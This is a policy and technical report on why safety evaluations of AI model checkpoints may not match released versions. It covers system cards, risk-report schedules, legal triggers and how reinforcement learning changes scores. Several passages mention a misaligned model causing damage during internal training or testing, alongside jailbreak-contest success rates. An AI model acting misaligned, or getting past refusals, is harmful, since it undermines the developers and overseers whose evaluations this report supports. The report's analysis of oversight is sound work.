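Frequent testing produces some false alarms by chance. Suppose five checkpoints are equally good and each has a 30% chance of completing a simulated attack. If each gets ten attempts, a particular checkpoint has about a 5% chance of succeeding at least six times, and there is about a 21% chance that at least one of the five will. A developer that reports the highest score across checkpoints, as Anthropic does for its biological tests, will therefore sometimes overestimate a model. The developer can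 check by retesting the high-scoring checkpoint. If the first result was luck, a second set of ten attempts has only about a 5% chance of reaching six successes.

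## The view that the released version is what should be tested

False alarms from unfinished checkpoints would matter less if testers waited for the version the developer intends to release. On this view, the developer finishes training, freezes the weights, has its own staff and outsiders test them, and then releases those same weights. The full evaluation still happens before launch, but it covers only this checkpoint, as do the published scores.

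### Why release makes a good unit

Almost everyone who uses a model uses a released version. Miriam Vogel, the head of EqualAI, pointed out in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that most people encounter AI through banks, news organisations and other companies that deploy it but did not build it. A bank choosing a model needs to know how the version it can buy behaves. Most criminals can also misuse only what the developer offers, because they can't steal the weights and have no accomplice inside the company.

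A score from an unfinished checkpoint can mislead these people in either direction. It may understate what the product can do, as AISI's first result for Mythos Preview did, or it may reflect faults that later training removes before release.

Released versions are also easier to compare. In December 2024, AISI (then called the AI Safety Institute) and its US counterpart published a joint test of an early version of OpenAI's o1. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) gave exact release dates for the rival models in the comparison and, in most cases, the dated identifiers that customers use to call them. Anyone with an account could repeat the test on the same version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet while it stayed on sale, but nobody outside OpenAI could repeat it on the early o1.

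A developer can compare its own checkpoints fairly by using the same tasks, scaffold and token budget, so some supporters of this view go too far when they claim that results are comparable only if everyone tests the released version. But if one company submits a half-trained checkpoint and another its finished model, the gap between their scores partly reflects when in training each model was tested.

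Full evaluations are also too expensive to repeat on every checkpoint. At AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, ten attempts at each of two cyber ranges can use 2 billion tokens. Twenty checkpoints would need up to 40 billion, not counting tests for biological risks. Good tasks are expensive as well. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request to build a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark from serious, unpublished software flaws. A single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and Canal would have to bid against the Russian and North Korean governments. A tester can buy a flaw once and use it on every checkpoint, but it loses its value as a test when someone publishes it.

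Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, wrote on X that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm," because a smart misaligned model could already do damage during training or internal tests. That is a good reason to test earlier as well, but it doesn't help the bank decide what to buy or justify publishing an early checkpoint's score under the finished product's name.

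### The dispute over o1

If this view is right, much of the testing developers do before release is also flawed, because they often test a checkpoint that is not the final one. OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, on 5 December 2024. Its system card showed that o1 scored worse on several of OpenAI's own tests than o1-preview, which the company had released in September. The industry analyst Dylan Patel suspected that OpenAI had compressed the model too much or cut its thinking time. An OpenAI employee who posts under the name Roon said instead that OpenAI had run some of the tests on an earlier checkpoint that was worse at following instructions, and that the released o1 was better than the preview "in every meaningful way".

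Mowshowitz (2024), in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, argued that this explanation made things worse. Roon had written that the tests for dangerous capabilities were meant to certify that a model was not dangerous, not to show off what it could do. Mowshowitz objected that certifying this requires an upper bound on the model's abilities, and OpenAI's tests gave only a lower bound. He was right, because a company that understates a model's abilities in a safety test may release something dangerous, whereas understating them in an advertisement mostly hurts the company itself.

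Mowshowitz assumed that the final o1 would have received the same risk ratings, which were medium for persuasion and for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and low for hacking and autonomy. He could not confirm this. On 11 December he asked OpenAI which results applied to the released model, and two days later he still had no substantive answer.

The government institutes also had trouble with their version, which made mistakes when calling tools and formatting its output. They adjusted their prompts and added simple ways for it to recover from errors, but warned that a version better optimized for tool use might still do better on many tests. They made no claims about other versions of o1.

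The institutes' results were mixed. On 40 hacking challenges from public competitions, o1 solved 45% at least once in ten attempts, against 35% for the best of the other models. On the UK institute's challenges for technical non-experts, it solved 79%, against 90% for the best of the others. Readers could not tell whether o1 was weaker on the second set or whether the early version had trouble using its tools. The institutes also described the model they tested in one place as "a version of o1 released on Dec 5, 2024", which makes it even harder to tell how close it was to the product.

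### The 2025 dispute over OpenAI's checkpoints

The argument came up again four months later, when OpenAI was preparing to launch o3. Cristina Criddle reported in the Financial Times that some testers had less than a week for their safety checks. Testers had six months for GPT-4, and one of them said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. A former member of OpenAI's technical staff called it "bad practice" for a company to evaluate one model and release another. OpenAI replied that the tested checkpoints were "basically identical" to what it launched. *Need Longer AI Testing Time* (Goldbach, 2025) reproduces Criddle's article.

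Criddle also described a bigger mismatch between the models tested and the models released. OpenAI had committed to fine-tuning its models for some safety tests, which means training them further on specialised data, such as virology, to see how dangerous a determined person could make them. According to Criddle, it had done this only in a limited way, with an older and less capable model. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* adds that the safety report for o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, included a fine-tuning result only for GPT-4o. The "basically identical" defence does not apply here, because GPT-4o and o3-mini are different models. OpenAI replied that there was no agreed recipe for fine-tuning tests and that its own methods were the best it could do.

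A tight launch schedule makes it hard to test the released version, because testers may have to start before training has finished. In July 2026 some testers told Axios that they were getting days instead of weeks for testing, and researchers often had to share one connection with a usage cap. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that outside evaluators often have little time and limited access, and that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means.

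### When "basically identical" is good enough

A conclusion about one checkpoint can carry over to another with different weights if the two are similar enough for that particular conclusion. OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* (2025) makes such a claim. OpenAI ran most of its tests on the launched checkpoint, but it used a near-final one for red-teaming and for two persuasion tests with human participants. For one red-teaming exercise, OpenAI put the near-final checkpoint into a public jailbreaking contest, where people try to get past a model's refusals, on 4 January 2025, 27 days before launch. OpenAI judged that the conclusions still held because the two checkpoints shared a base and the later one had only "small incremental post training improvements".

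It was reasonable to repeat the quick tests on the final version and carry over the results of the slow ones, but a small amount of training can have a large effect. An agent that calls its tools incorrectly will fail however well it reasons. METR estimated that about 70% of the failures it saw when testing o1 were probably spurious, for example because the model had used the tools wrongly. If a model passes 30% of its attempts and 70% of its failures are of this kind, a little extra training that fixed all of them could raise its pass rate to as much as 79%.

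A developer that wants outsiders to believe two checkpoints are equivalent should describe the training that separates them. A week of reinforcement learning on long programming tasks might teach the model to break into networks, which a week of training it to be more polite is unlikely to do. The developer should also decide in advance how large a difference would change its conclusion, and run both checkpoints under the same conditions on the same tasks, which need to be hard enough that the model sometimes fails.

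Equal scores are weak evidence that two checkpoints are equally capable if each made few attempts. If each passes 5 of 10, the 95% interval for the difference between their true pass rates extends about 37 percentage points in either direction, compared with about 14 points if each passes 50 of 100. A developer can run hundreds of automated attempts, but it can't ask experts to repeat weeks of red-teaming that often.

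The comparison also has to cover the ability in question, because models with similar overall scores can differ a lot on a particular ability. Anthropic's general capability index puts Mythos 5.1 at 162.0 and Claude Opus 5, another Anthropic model, at 160.7, with widely overlapping intervals. Yet Mythos 5.1 did substantially better on almost all the hacking tests in its system card. These are separate models, though, not two checkpoints from one run.

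Evidence must be more precise when a model is closer to a limit. OpenAI's policy at the time allowed it to release only models that it rated medium or lower after adding safeguards. It rated o3-mini medium for persuasion, and two of the persuasion results came from the near-final checkpoint. A modest underestimate would not have mattered if those results were far below the level for a high rating, but OpenAI would have needed to repeat the tests if they were just below it.

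For safeguards, the developer has to rule out that the final version is easier to misuse than the one tested. In the jailbreaking contest, attackers succeeded against the near-final o3-mini in 3.6% of attempts, compared with 1.9% for o1. Training that made the model more helpful could have raised o3-mini's rate without improving its score on any capability test.

### Late fixes and blocked tests

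A strict rule that developers may release only the exact version they tested is awkward, because tests are meant to find faults, and fixing a fault creates a new version that must be tested again. In April 2026, OpenAI said that it had fixed a problem with GPT-5.5's safeguards and that its own campaigns with outside red-teamers had confirmed the result. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that AISI was unable to test the final configuration properly, and complained that the public had only OpenAI's word that it was safe.

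OpenAI could have avoided this by giving AISI the final configuration and enough time to test it. But repeating every test after every fix would be excessive. If a full evaluation takes two weeks, a developer that makes three fixes one after another will need eight weeks, including the first evaluation, and may prefer to leave a small fault alone to avoid the delay. It would be better to repeat only the tests that the fix could plausibly affect, and to let any outside tester who found the fault check the final version.

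Testing a product after launch does not solve the problem either, because its safeguards can interfere with the tests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a June 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes independent tests of Claude Fable 5 in which the model refused some prompts or Opus 4.8 answered them instead. Anthropic also required users to let it keep their prompts and outputs for 30 days, so some evaluators held back their private test questions. These tests showed fairly well what a customer would experience, but they were a poor guide to what the weights could do if someone stole them or got past the classifiers. Testers need a version without the safeguards to measure that, and most customers never get one.

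Even a launched product may have settings that the main tests do not cover. GPT-5.5 Pro is the same underlying model as GPT-5.5 but does more computing in parallel before answering. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 (2026) describes the ordinary version's safety results as "strong proxies" for Pro, and OpenAI tests Pro separately when it thinks the extra computing could materially affect a risk. Mowshowitz complained about the same gap in 2024, when OpenAI launched o1 pro without making clear which results applied to it.

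### How system cards identify the version tested

Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May 2026, reports results for the final snapshot by default, as the Mythos Preview card did. The September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 does the same and names the configuration used in each test. Anthropic uses Mythos 5.1 to measure underlying abilities and Fable 5.1 to measure what the public will experience.

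OpenAI has published new test results when it changed a model it had already released. For its August 2026 updates to GPT-5.6, it ran safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings, because most people use those, and capability tests at maximum effort to get an upper bound. The GPT-6 Astra card warns that its comparison scores for older models may come from later versions of those models, and so may differ from the scores OpenAI published at launch. A reader who compares GPT-5.6 Sol's launch score from one card with Astra's score from another may therefore be comparing the wrong versions.

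A card needs correct test conditions as well as the name of the version tested. In June, Anthropic corrected the Opus 4.8 card, which had given a one-million-token limit for a test that had none. In September, OpenAI revised Astra's scores on a set of health tests because it had set up the original runs incorrectly. Both companies listed the changes at the top of the card, so readers could see which results to discard.

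The version tested is least clear for outside tests. Before launching Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave METR access for 10 business days. METR ran a few tests of its own but relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. The card's default implies that METR tested the final snapshot, but outside evaluators sometimes get other snapshots. METR's published summary refers only to "Mythos 5.1", so readers cannot be sure which snapshot it describes.

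## The view that reviews should run on a calendar and cover all of a developer's models

A developer can train past a checkpoint within days, and one release name can cover several sets of weights. Some people therefore want to tie safety reviews to dates rather than to checkpoints or releases. On a fixed schedule, the developer would assess every model it has, including those it never plans to release, and publish a judgment of the risk. A company's annual accounts similarly describe everything the company owned on one day.

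Anthropic has worked roughly like this since February 2026. Its earlier policy, and similar ones from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, called for new tests after a certain amount of additional training.

### Triggers based on compute and months

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, required new tests for dangerous capabilities whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, and also every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 called for tests after more than a twofold increase in effective compute or a major algorithmic breakthrough. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 aimed for tests at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

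Compute is the number of calculations used to train a model. Effective compute also accounts for better methods. If a developer uses three times as much compute, and its new algorithm gets three times as much out of each calculation, effective compute grows ninefold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 2026) uses these figures as an example of a year's progress. At that pace, effective compute would double about every four months, quadruple about every seven and a half, and grow sixfold about every ten.

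A developer can work out before training starts when it will reach a compute trigger, and the trigger applies whether or not the developer plans a release. But compute triggers often miss gains from post-training. Suppose pretraining took 100 units of compute and reinforcement learning took 10. Doubling the reinforcement learning would raise the total from 110 to 120, or only 9%. The model may have become much better at long tasks, but none of the three compute triggers would require a new test. Anthropic and Google DeepMind needed their three-month rules for such cases.

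Anthropic's first policy also included a safety buffer. The tests were supposed to give a warning while the model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from the dangerous level. When Anthropic replaced the policy in October 2024, it reviewed how well it had followed the rules, and the review is still on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). The latest tests had finished three days late, and some had left out basic ways of improving a model's performance, such as having it reason step by step. In one domain, Anthropic hadn't designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer, and it admitted that its techniques couldn't predict buffers with confidence anyway.

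The missing buffer matters much more than the three days. Testing every three months is safe only if a model with a reassuring result can't develop a dangerous capability in that time, and Anthropic could not show this with confidence.

Anthropic responded by testing less often. It found that the three-month schedule had forced teams to prioritize frequent tests over more comprehensive ones and better methods. The new policy kept the fourfold compute trigger but allowed six months of post-training improvements to build up, and replaced the sixfold buffer with informal estimates of future progress. Anthropic had a point, since a rushed test can miss an ability that a careful one would find. But the timing was unfortunate, because OpenAI had released o1-preview a month earlier and reinforcement learning was becoming a much more important source of progress.

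### How Risk Reports work

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 24 February 2026, the day its staff got access to Mythos Preview. In it, Anthropic promised to publish a Risk Report on all its public models every three to six months. The report would also cover any internal model that Anthropic determined could pose significant risks beyond those of the public ones. It would automatically cover any model that Anthropic used for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

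In a Risk Report, Anthropic has to explain how its models could contribute to a catastrophe, what its tests found, which safeguards it uses, and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. If it has started using new models internally since the last report, it also has to consider whether those decisions still look reasonable.

In addition to its scheduled reports, Anthropic had to publish a discussion whenever it released a model "significantly more capable" than those in the latest report, explaining how the new model changed the analysis. For an internal model, the discussion was due within 30 days of Anthropic determining that the model belonged in a Risk Report.

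Anthropic needed the rule on releases within six weeks of its February report. The most capable model in that report was Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic then released Mythos Preview, which it judged significantly more capable. It discussed the change in the model's system card and published a separate update on alignment risk. Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risks were still low, but it was less confident about automated research than it had been for any earlier model. It also admitted that, late in its evaluations, it had found oversights that put it at risk of underestimating its models' capabilities. Under a purely calendar-based policy, this analysis could have waited until August.

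The weakness is that Anthropic decides what counts as "significantly more capable", and the policy gives no figure. A fourfold increase in effective compute was a crude measure, but an auditor with access to the training records could have checked it. A company can also delay the 30-day deadline by delaying tests of an internal model, because the 30 days start when Anthropic makes its determination. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for 42 days before the public saw any analysis, and that did not necessarily break the rule.

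Version 3.4, in force since July, narrows the conditions for early updates on internal models. Anthropic must publish one only if the model could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those Anthropic has already analysed publicly. The policy's main risk categories are known and novel chemical or biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research, so hacking ability is not among them.

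Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls leaving out cyber risks "odd, even now". He understands the argument that cyberattacks alone may not be catastrophic enough, but thinks Anthropic has to deal with them in practice. The two Mythos checkpoints support his view. If a later checkpoint, used only by staff, were twice as likely as an earlier one to take over a company network, that increase alone would not oblige Anthropic to publish anything within 30 days.

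### The model that Anthropic never planned to release

Anthropic's second Risk Report came out on 14 August 2026 and covered a model that would never have appeared in a system card. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2" as a "noticeable improvement" for many internal tasks. Its staff were using Model 2 and Mythos 5 "heavily" for coding and agentic work. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions it trains but doesn't intend to release.

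This is the best evidence for reviewing everything a developer has. An evaluator who tested only released models would have missed Model 2, and one who followed models through training towards launch might have missed it too, because it was not heading for a launch. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) centres its misalignment analysis on Mythos 5 and Model 2 and covers other models in a separate section.

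A company-wide review can also cover changes outside the models' weights. In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Such incidents can show that a company's safeguards are weaker than it thought, even if its models have not changed since the last review.

### How quickly a report goes out of date

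The August report described Anthropic's models as of 15 July, 30 days before publication, which is the longest gap version 3.4 allows. Anthropic introduced this "coverage date" so that it could write a thorough report without adding last-minute changes. But it launched Mythos 5.1 in September, and the next Risk Report isn't due until February 2027. By then, the most recent report could describe the company's models as they were seven months earlier. The system card for Mythos 5.1 fills part of this gap, but only because Anthropic released that model.

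Outside reviews take longer still. METR staff published a review of the August report's misalignment section on 20 October, 97 days after the coverage date (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They describe their work as "relatively lightweight" and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but removed nothing. METR published its review of the section on automated research on 5 November, 113 days after the coverage date. METR had seen much more non-public data for this review, but it was still judging the models of 15 July.

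Anthropic asks outside reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days of receiving a report. But it has to arrange a full outside review only in some cases, such as when a report covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's automated-research threshold and the report's public version leaves out important information.

Faster progress makes a fixed interval less safe. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's finding that capabilities are now advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. If the central estimate is right, six months now contains about as much progress as a year did then. Compute triggers would have adjusted at least partly, because a developer that scales up faster reaches the next trigger sooner, but a calendar interval stays the same until somebody decides to shorten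 it.

### New reports that rest on old or weak evidence

A developer can publish a new report without running new tests. Anthropic could, for example, keep citing the slower trials it ran on an earlier snapshot of Mythos Preview. The policy also allows it to analyse similar models together if it justifies the grouping. This saves work, but the two Mythos checkpoints would have seemed obvious models to group, even though they probably differed in hacking ability.

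The evidence can also be weak from the start. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the February report's section on automated research. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. It based this partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

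METR wrote that it would likely have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if the report had been its only evidence. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the release of Opus 4.6, including METR's own evaluations and the lack of public reports of the model automating research in a key field.

Waiting improved this assessment. People had used Opus 4.6 for months and would probably have noticed if it could replace a research team. But this evidence arrived only after the model was in wide use, which would have been too late if the risk had been high. By the time METR published its review, Anthropic had also released Mythos Preview, and the reassuring findings did not apply to that model.

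METR recommended larger surveys with more precise answer options, and measures that would give earlier warning of progress. Anthropic could also state, for each important result in a Risk Report, which checkpoint it tested and when. Readers could then see how much of the evidence was new.

### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind do now

OpenAI's April 2025 framework applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a dangerous capability level for which OpenAI has not already assessed its safeguards. It has no fixed compute trigger. Incremental updates count if they bring an unexpectedly large increase in capability. This approach is sensible, but OpenAI has to run some tests on an update before it can discover such an increase.

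Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, had criticised the company for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models. The same week, OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. Under a company-wide review, OpenAI would have had to account for GPT-4.1 anyway, so it would have had less to gain from classifying the model as non-frontier.

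Google DeepMind has also dropped its sixfold trigger. Under its September 2025 framework, it assesses a new frontier model before the first external deployment, and later versions if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. This rule fits the Mythos case well because it covers later versions of the same model. But Google DeepMind decides what counts as "material", as Anthropic does with "significant".

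### Legal duties when a model changes

Lawmakers have also mostly avoided defining a substantial change numerically. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one, but it does not define "substantially modified". Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must instead explain in their safety frameworks how they decide that a model has changed enough to qualify.

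Under SB 53, deploying a model means making it available to third parties, so a better checkpoint that only staff use does not require a public report. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers must still send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The public does not automatically see these summaries.

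New York's legislature passed a different version of this idea in June 2025. Its RAISE Act required large developers to review their safety protocols every year to account for changes in their models' capabilities. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December, after agreeing with legislators to bring it much closer to California's law. An annual review would have been easy to enforce, but Anthropic went from Opus 4.6 to Mythos 5.1 in about seven months.

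The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, combines the two approaches. Companies that sign it must update a model's risk assessment when they have reason to believe that it no longer holds, for instance because further post-training, new tools or more computing power during use have materially changed what the model can do. If a company made the change deliberately, it must finish updating the assessment before putting the changed model on the market. Signatories must also update the assessments of their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

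The European Commission's guidelines do set a compute threshold for cases where one company modifies another's model. The second company generally becomes responsible for the result as a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into training the original. In the earlier example, 10 extra units of reinforcement learning on top of 110 would fall far short of that threshold, however much the model improved.

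Of these rules, the EU code would have dealt best with the second Mythos checkpoint, because it requires new assessments when a model's capabilities change and also sets a maximum interval between assessments. But most of its duties, like California's public reports, concern models that reach the market. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, propose that developers prepare a risk report whenever they start using a substantially more capable model internally.

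### Regulating developers instead of models

The law could regulate companies instead of individual models, as Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a June 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. They argued that special duties should apply to a few large companies at the frontier of AI development, identified by features such as their spending on AI research. These duties could cover how a company trains, secures and uses all its models, so regulators would not need to decide whether a particular checkpoint counts as new.

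METR reached a similar position on its own assessments. Its *Progress Report* (2025) describes a plan to periodically assess the risk of losing control of AI for "each company as an entity" and combine the results into a public judgment on the whole industry. METR followed this plan in its 2026 work on the internal models of four companies. The approach suits risks that depend as much on a company's security and monitoring as on the abilities of one model.

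A company-wide review also requires a lot of confidential information. Anthropic cut evidence from METR's October assessment of the company and, according to METR, said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a legitimate concern, but outsiders have to take a company-wide verdict largely on trust if the supporting evidence is secret. A regulator with legal powers could at least see the evidence, even if it could not publish it.

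A spending threshold would also miss some capability jumps. A small company can download a model with open weights, train it further on hacking tasks, and end up with a far more dangerous model. The company might never spend enough to come under rules for large developers, so regulators would still need a rule that applies to the model itself.

Company-wide reviews cannot replace tests of particular weights. A regulator checking whether a company's models can break into networks needs results from specific checkpoints, and so does a bank that wants to buy one of those models. Regular reviews can ensure that no model goes unexamined for more than a few months. How much risk can build up in those months depends on how much more capable a model typically becomes with further training.

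## How much further training of one model changes what it can do

Further training can change a model's scores a great deal or hardly at all. One open model gained 20 points on an instruction-following test in three weeks. A smaller model from the same family barely improved at reasoning, even though its reinforcement learning ran more than twice as long as before. Most of the public evidence comes from open models, because companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI rarely publish scores for successive checkpoints of one run.

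### How reinforcement learning raises scores

GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used training algorithm, compares a model's attempts at the same task with each other. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used it to train two open models on 48,000 mathematics problems. Each model trained for 200 steps, and at each step it wrote 16 answers to each of 512 problems.

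Suppose 4 of the 16 answers to one problem are right. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, so the average is 0.25. The algorithm subtracts this average from each score, which leaves +0.75 for the right answers and −0.25 for the wrong ones. It usually rescales these results. It then adjusts the weights so that the tokens in the right answers become more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. The slightly changed model generates the next batch of answers.

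The model can learn only from differences among its own attempts, though nobody has to show it a correct solution. If all 16 answers are wrong, or all 16 are right, they all get zero after the subtraction and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 15% chance of getting at least one right answer in 16. At a success rate of 20%, the chance is 97%. Progress on a hard problem therefore tends to start slowly, speed up once the model occasionally succeeds, and slow down again when few failures remain.

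Most of the time and energy goes into producing the attempts. In Ai2's training of Olmo 3, this took more of both than updating the weights, according to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026). Companies have still rapidly increased the compute they use for reinforcement learning. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, note that the Chinese company DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour) on reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, an early reasoning model. That was only 3.75% of the compute for pretraining, but OpenAI then increased its own reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3. The more compute a developer uses at this stage, the more a model can change between its first and last checkpoints.

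### The shape of the curve

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours studying how scores rise with compute. They found that an S-shaped curve fits well:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R(C) is the share of attempts that succeed after the developer has spent compute C on reinforcement learning. R₀ is the share before reinforcement learning, and A is the ceiling the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

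For example, if a model starts at a success rate of 30% and has a ceiling of 60%, with B equal to 1, increasing the compute from half of C_mid to C_mid raises its success rate from 40% to 45%. Going from 8 times C_mid to 16 times raises it only from 56.7% to 58.2%, even though this doubling adds 16 times as much compute as the earlier one.

The curve can also predict later scores. Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model and extrapolated to 100,000. The actual scores closely followed the prediction. A developer with a stable training method can therefore often predict roughly how much another few weeks of training will raise scores.

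A plateau, however, may come from the training method rather than the model. When Khatri and colleagues did the calculations in the model's final layer at higher numerical precision, the estimated ceiling rose from 52% to 61%. Other changes mostly affected how fast the model approached its ceiling. If a developer fixed a fault like this after scores leveled off and then resumed training, the next checkpoint might improve much more than expected from the earlier scores.

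Two other studies found regular patterns. *Predictable GRPO* (2026) describes training in three phases and fits the scores of three models well with a single formula. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) found that the most important part of the change in weights followed an almost straight line in eight models. By extending this line from early training, researchers kept more than 96% of the final reasoning performance while training up to 2.5 times faster. If this also works for the largest models, a thief with several early checkpoints might be able to approximate a later one.

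Pretraining also affects how capable a model is after further training. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) tested this with chess models that first learned from human play and then improved through reinforcement learning. Their pretraining loss predicted how well they played after reinforcement learning. This is encouraging for developers who want early forecasts, but training a chess model is much simpler than training a commercial agent, where a company can keep adding new kinds of tasks.

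These forecasts work best for the kind of task the model is training on. Khatri and colleagues tested on single mathematics questions, not long chains of actions, and took them from the same collection as their training problems. Cheng and colleagues tried both an S-shaped curve and a simpler one in which every doubling of compute adds the same number of points. How well the curves predicted later scores depended on the training data and the subject of the test. A developer that trains a model on programming should therefore be much less confident in a forecast of its hacking ability than in a forecast of its programming scores.

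### Olmo 3 after 21 more days

The cleanest public comparison of two checkpoints comes from Ai2, which changed almost nothing except the amount of training. Ai2 released its 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think in November 2025 after 750 steps of reinforcement learning, then resumed the same run with the same tasks and stopped at step 2,300. The extra training took 21 days on 224 GPUs, or about 113,000 GPU-hours.

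| Test | What it covers | Olmo 3 (750 steps) | Olmo 3.1 (2,300 steps) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | competition mathematics | 72.5 | 78.1 | +5.6 |
| AIME 2024 | competition mathematics | 76.8 | 80.6 | +3.8 |
| MATH | easier competition mathematics | 96.1 | 96.2 | +0.1 |
| ZebraLogic | logic puzzles | 76.0 | 80.1 | +4.1 |
| IFBench | precise instructions | 47.6 | 68.1 | +20.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | programming | 83.5 | 83.3 | −0.2 |
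| GPQA | advanced science questions | 58.1 | 56.7 | −1.4 |
| AlpacaEval | open-ended chat | 74.2 | 69.1 | −5.1 |
| Safety | average of safety tests | 68.8 | 83.6 | +14.8 |

Chance is unlikely to explain the largest changes. Ai2 repeated its tests on 14 models and found that the standard deviation between runs was about half a point on AIME 2024 and about 1.5 points on GPQA, so the small drop on GPQA may be random. The drop in chat is about three times the typical random difference between two runs. However, AIME 2025 has only 30 questions, so a gain of 5.6 points is fewer than two more correct answers, and a different set of questions could have given a noticeably different gain.

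The first 750 steps of reinforcement learning added 1.8 points on AIME 2025, and the next 1,550 added 5.6, which is more per step. The small early gain was therefore not a sign that the model was near its limit. Ai2 stopped training because of limited computing power and noted that performance "had not yet fully saturated".

The improvement was also uneven, which the average doesn't show. Ai2's announcement mentioned stronger coding, but none of Olmo 3.1's three coding scores changed by more than 0.3 points. A bank would have had a very good reason to switch to Olmo 3.1 if it needed a model to follow detailed instructions, but little reason if it wanted one for programming.

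### When an extra round adds little reasoning

The smaller Olmo 3 Think, with 7 billion parameters, gained much less from a similar extension. AIML-TUDA, a machine learning lab at the Technical University of Darmstadt, trained Ai2's released weights for 1,850 more steps, about one more pass through the original tasks. It used Ai2's method and added no new data. The lab called the result Olmo 3.1 7B Think, although it is not an Ai2 release.

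The model's average reasoning score rose by 0.9 points, from 75.8 to 76.7. Its mathematics score fell by 0.5 and its coding score by 1.6, which the lab considers within noise. Instruction following improved by 6.6 points and safety by 3.8, but chat fell by 10.5. The lab describes the loss in chat as a known drawback of long training with automatically checked rewards.

The smaller model may have been closer to its ceiling. Khatri and colleagues found that larger models reach higher ceilings, and the small Olmo had trained for about 1,500 steps before the extension, compared with 750 for the large one. Steps are not directly comparable between models of different sizes, so this is only a plausible explanation. But both models got better at following instructions and worse at chat.

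Another pass through the same tasks can therefore add five points to one model's mathematics score and nothing to another's. The number of training days or steps only weakly indicates how much a model has changed, unless the developer also knows where the model is on its learning curve.

### DeepSeek-R1 and its update

DeepSeek's update to R1 brought a larger gain, but the comparison is less clean. The company released R1 in January 2025 and R1-0528, which uses the same pretrained base, in May. DeepSeek reported that accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 70% to 87.5%, so the error rate fell by more than half.

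The larger Olmo 3.1 is the product of one continued run. Another team produced the Darmstadt model by continuing training with the same method. R1-0528 is best understood as a new round of post-training, because DeepSeek used more compute and changed its algorithms. Its gain therefore doesn't show how much R1 would have improved if DeepSeek had just continued the original run.

R1-0528 also reasons for longer. DeepSeek reported that it used an average of 23,000 tokens per AIME question, up from 12,000. The new version may have learned better methods, but it also had more room to check its work and try another approach. Testers with a limit of 16,000 tokens would probably have cut it off on many questions and seen a smaller improvement. Customers also pay for those tokens, so a model that scores higher per question does not necessarily do more for the same money.

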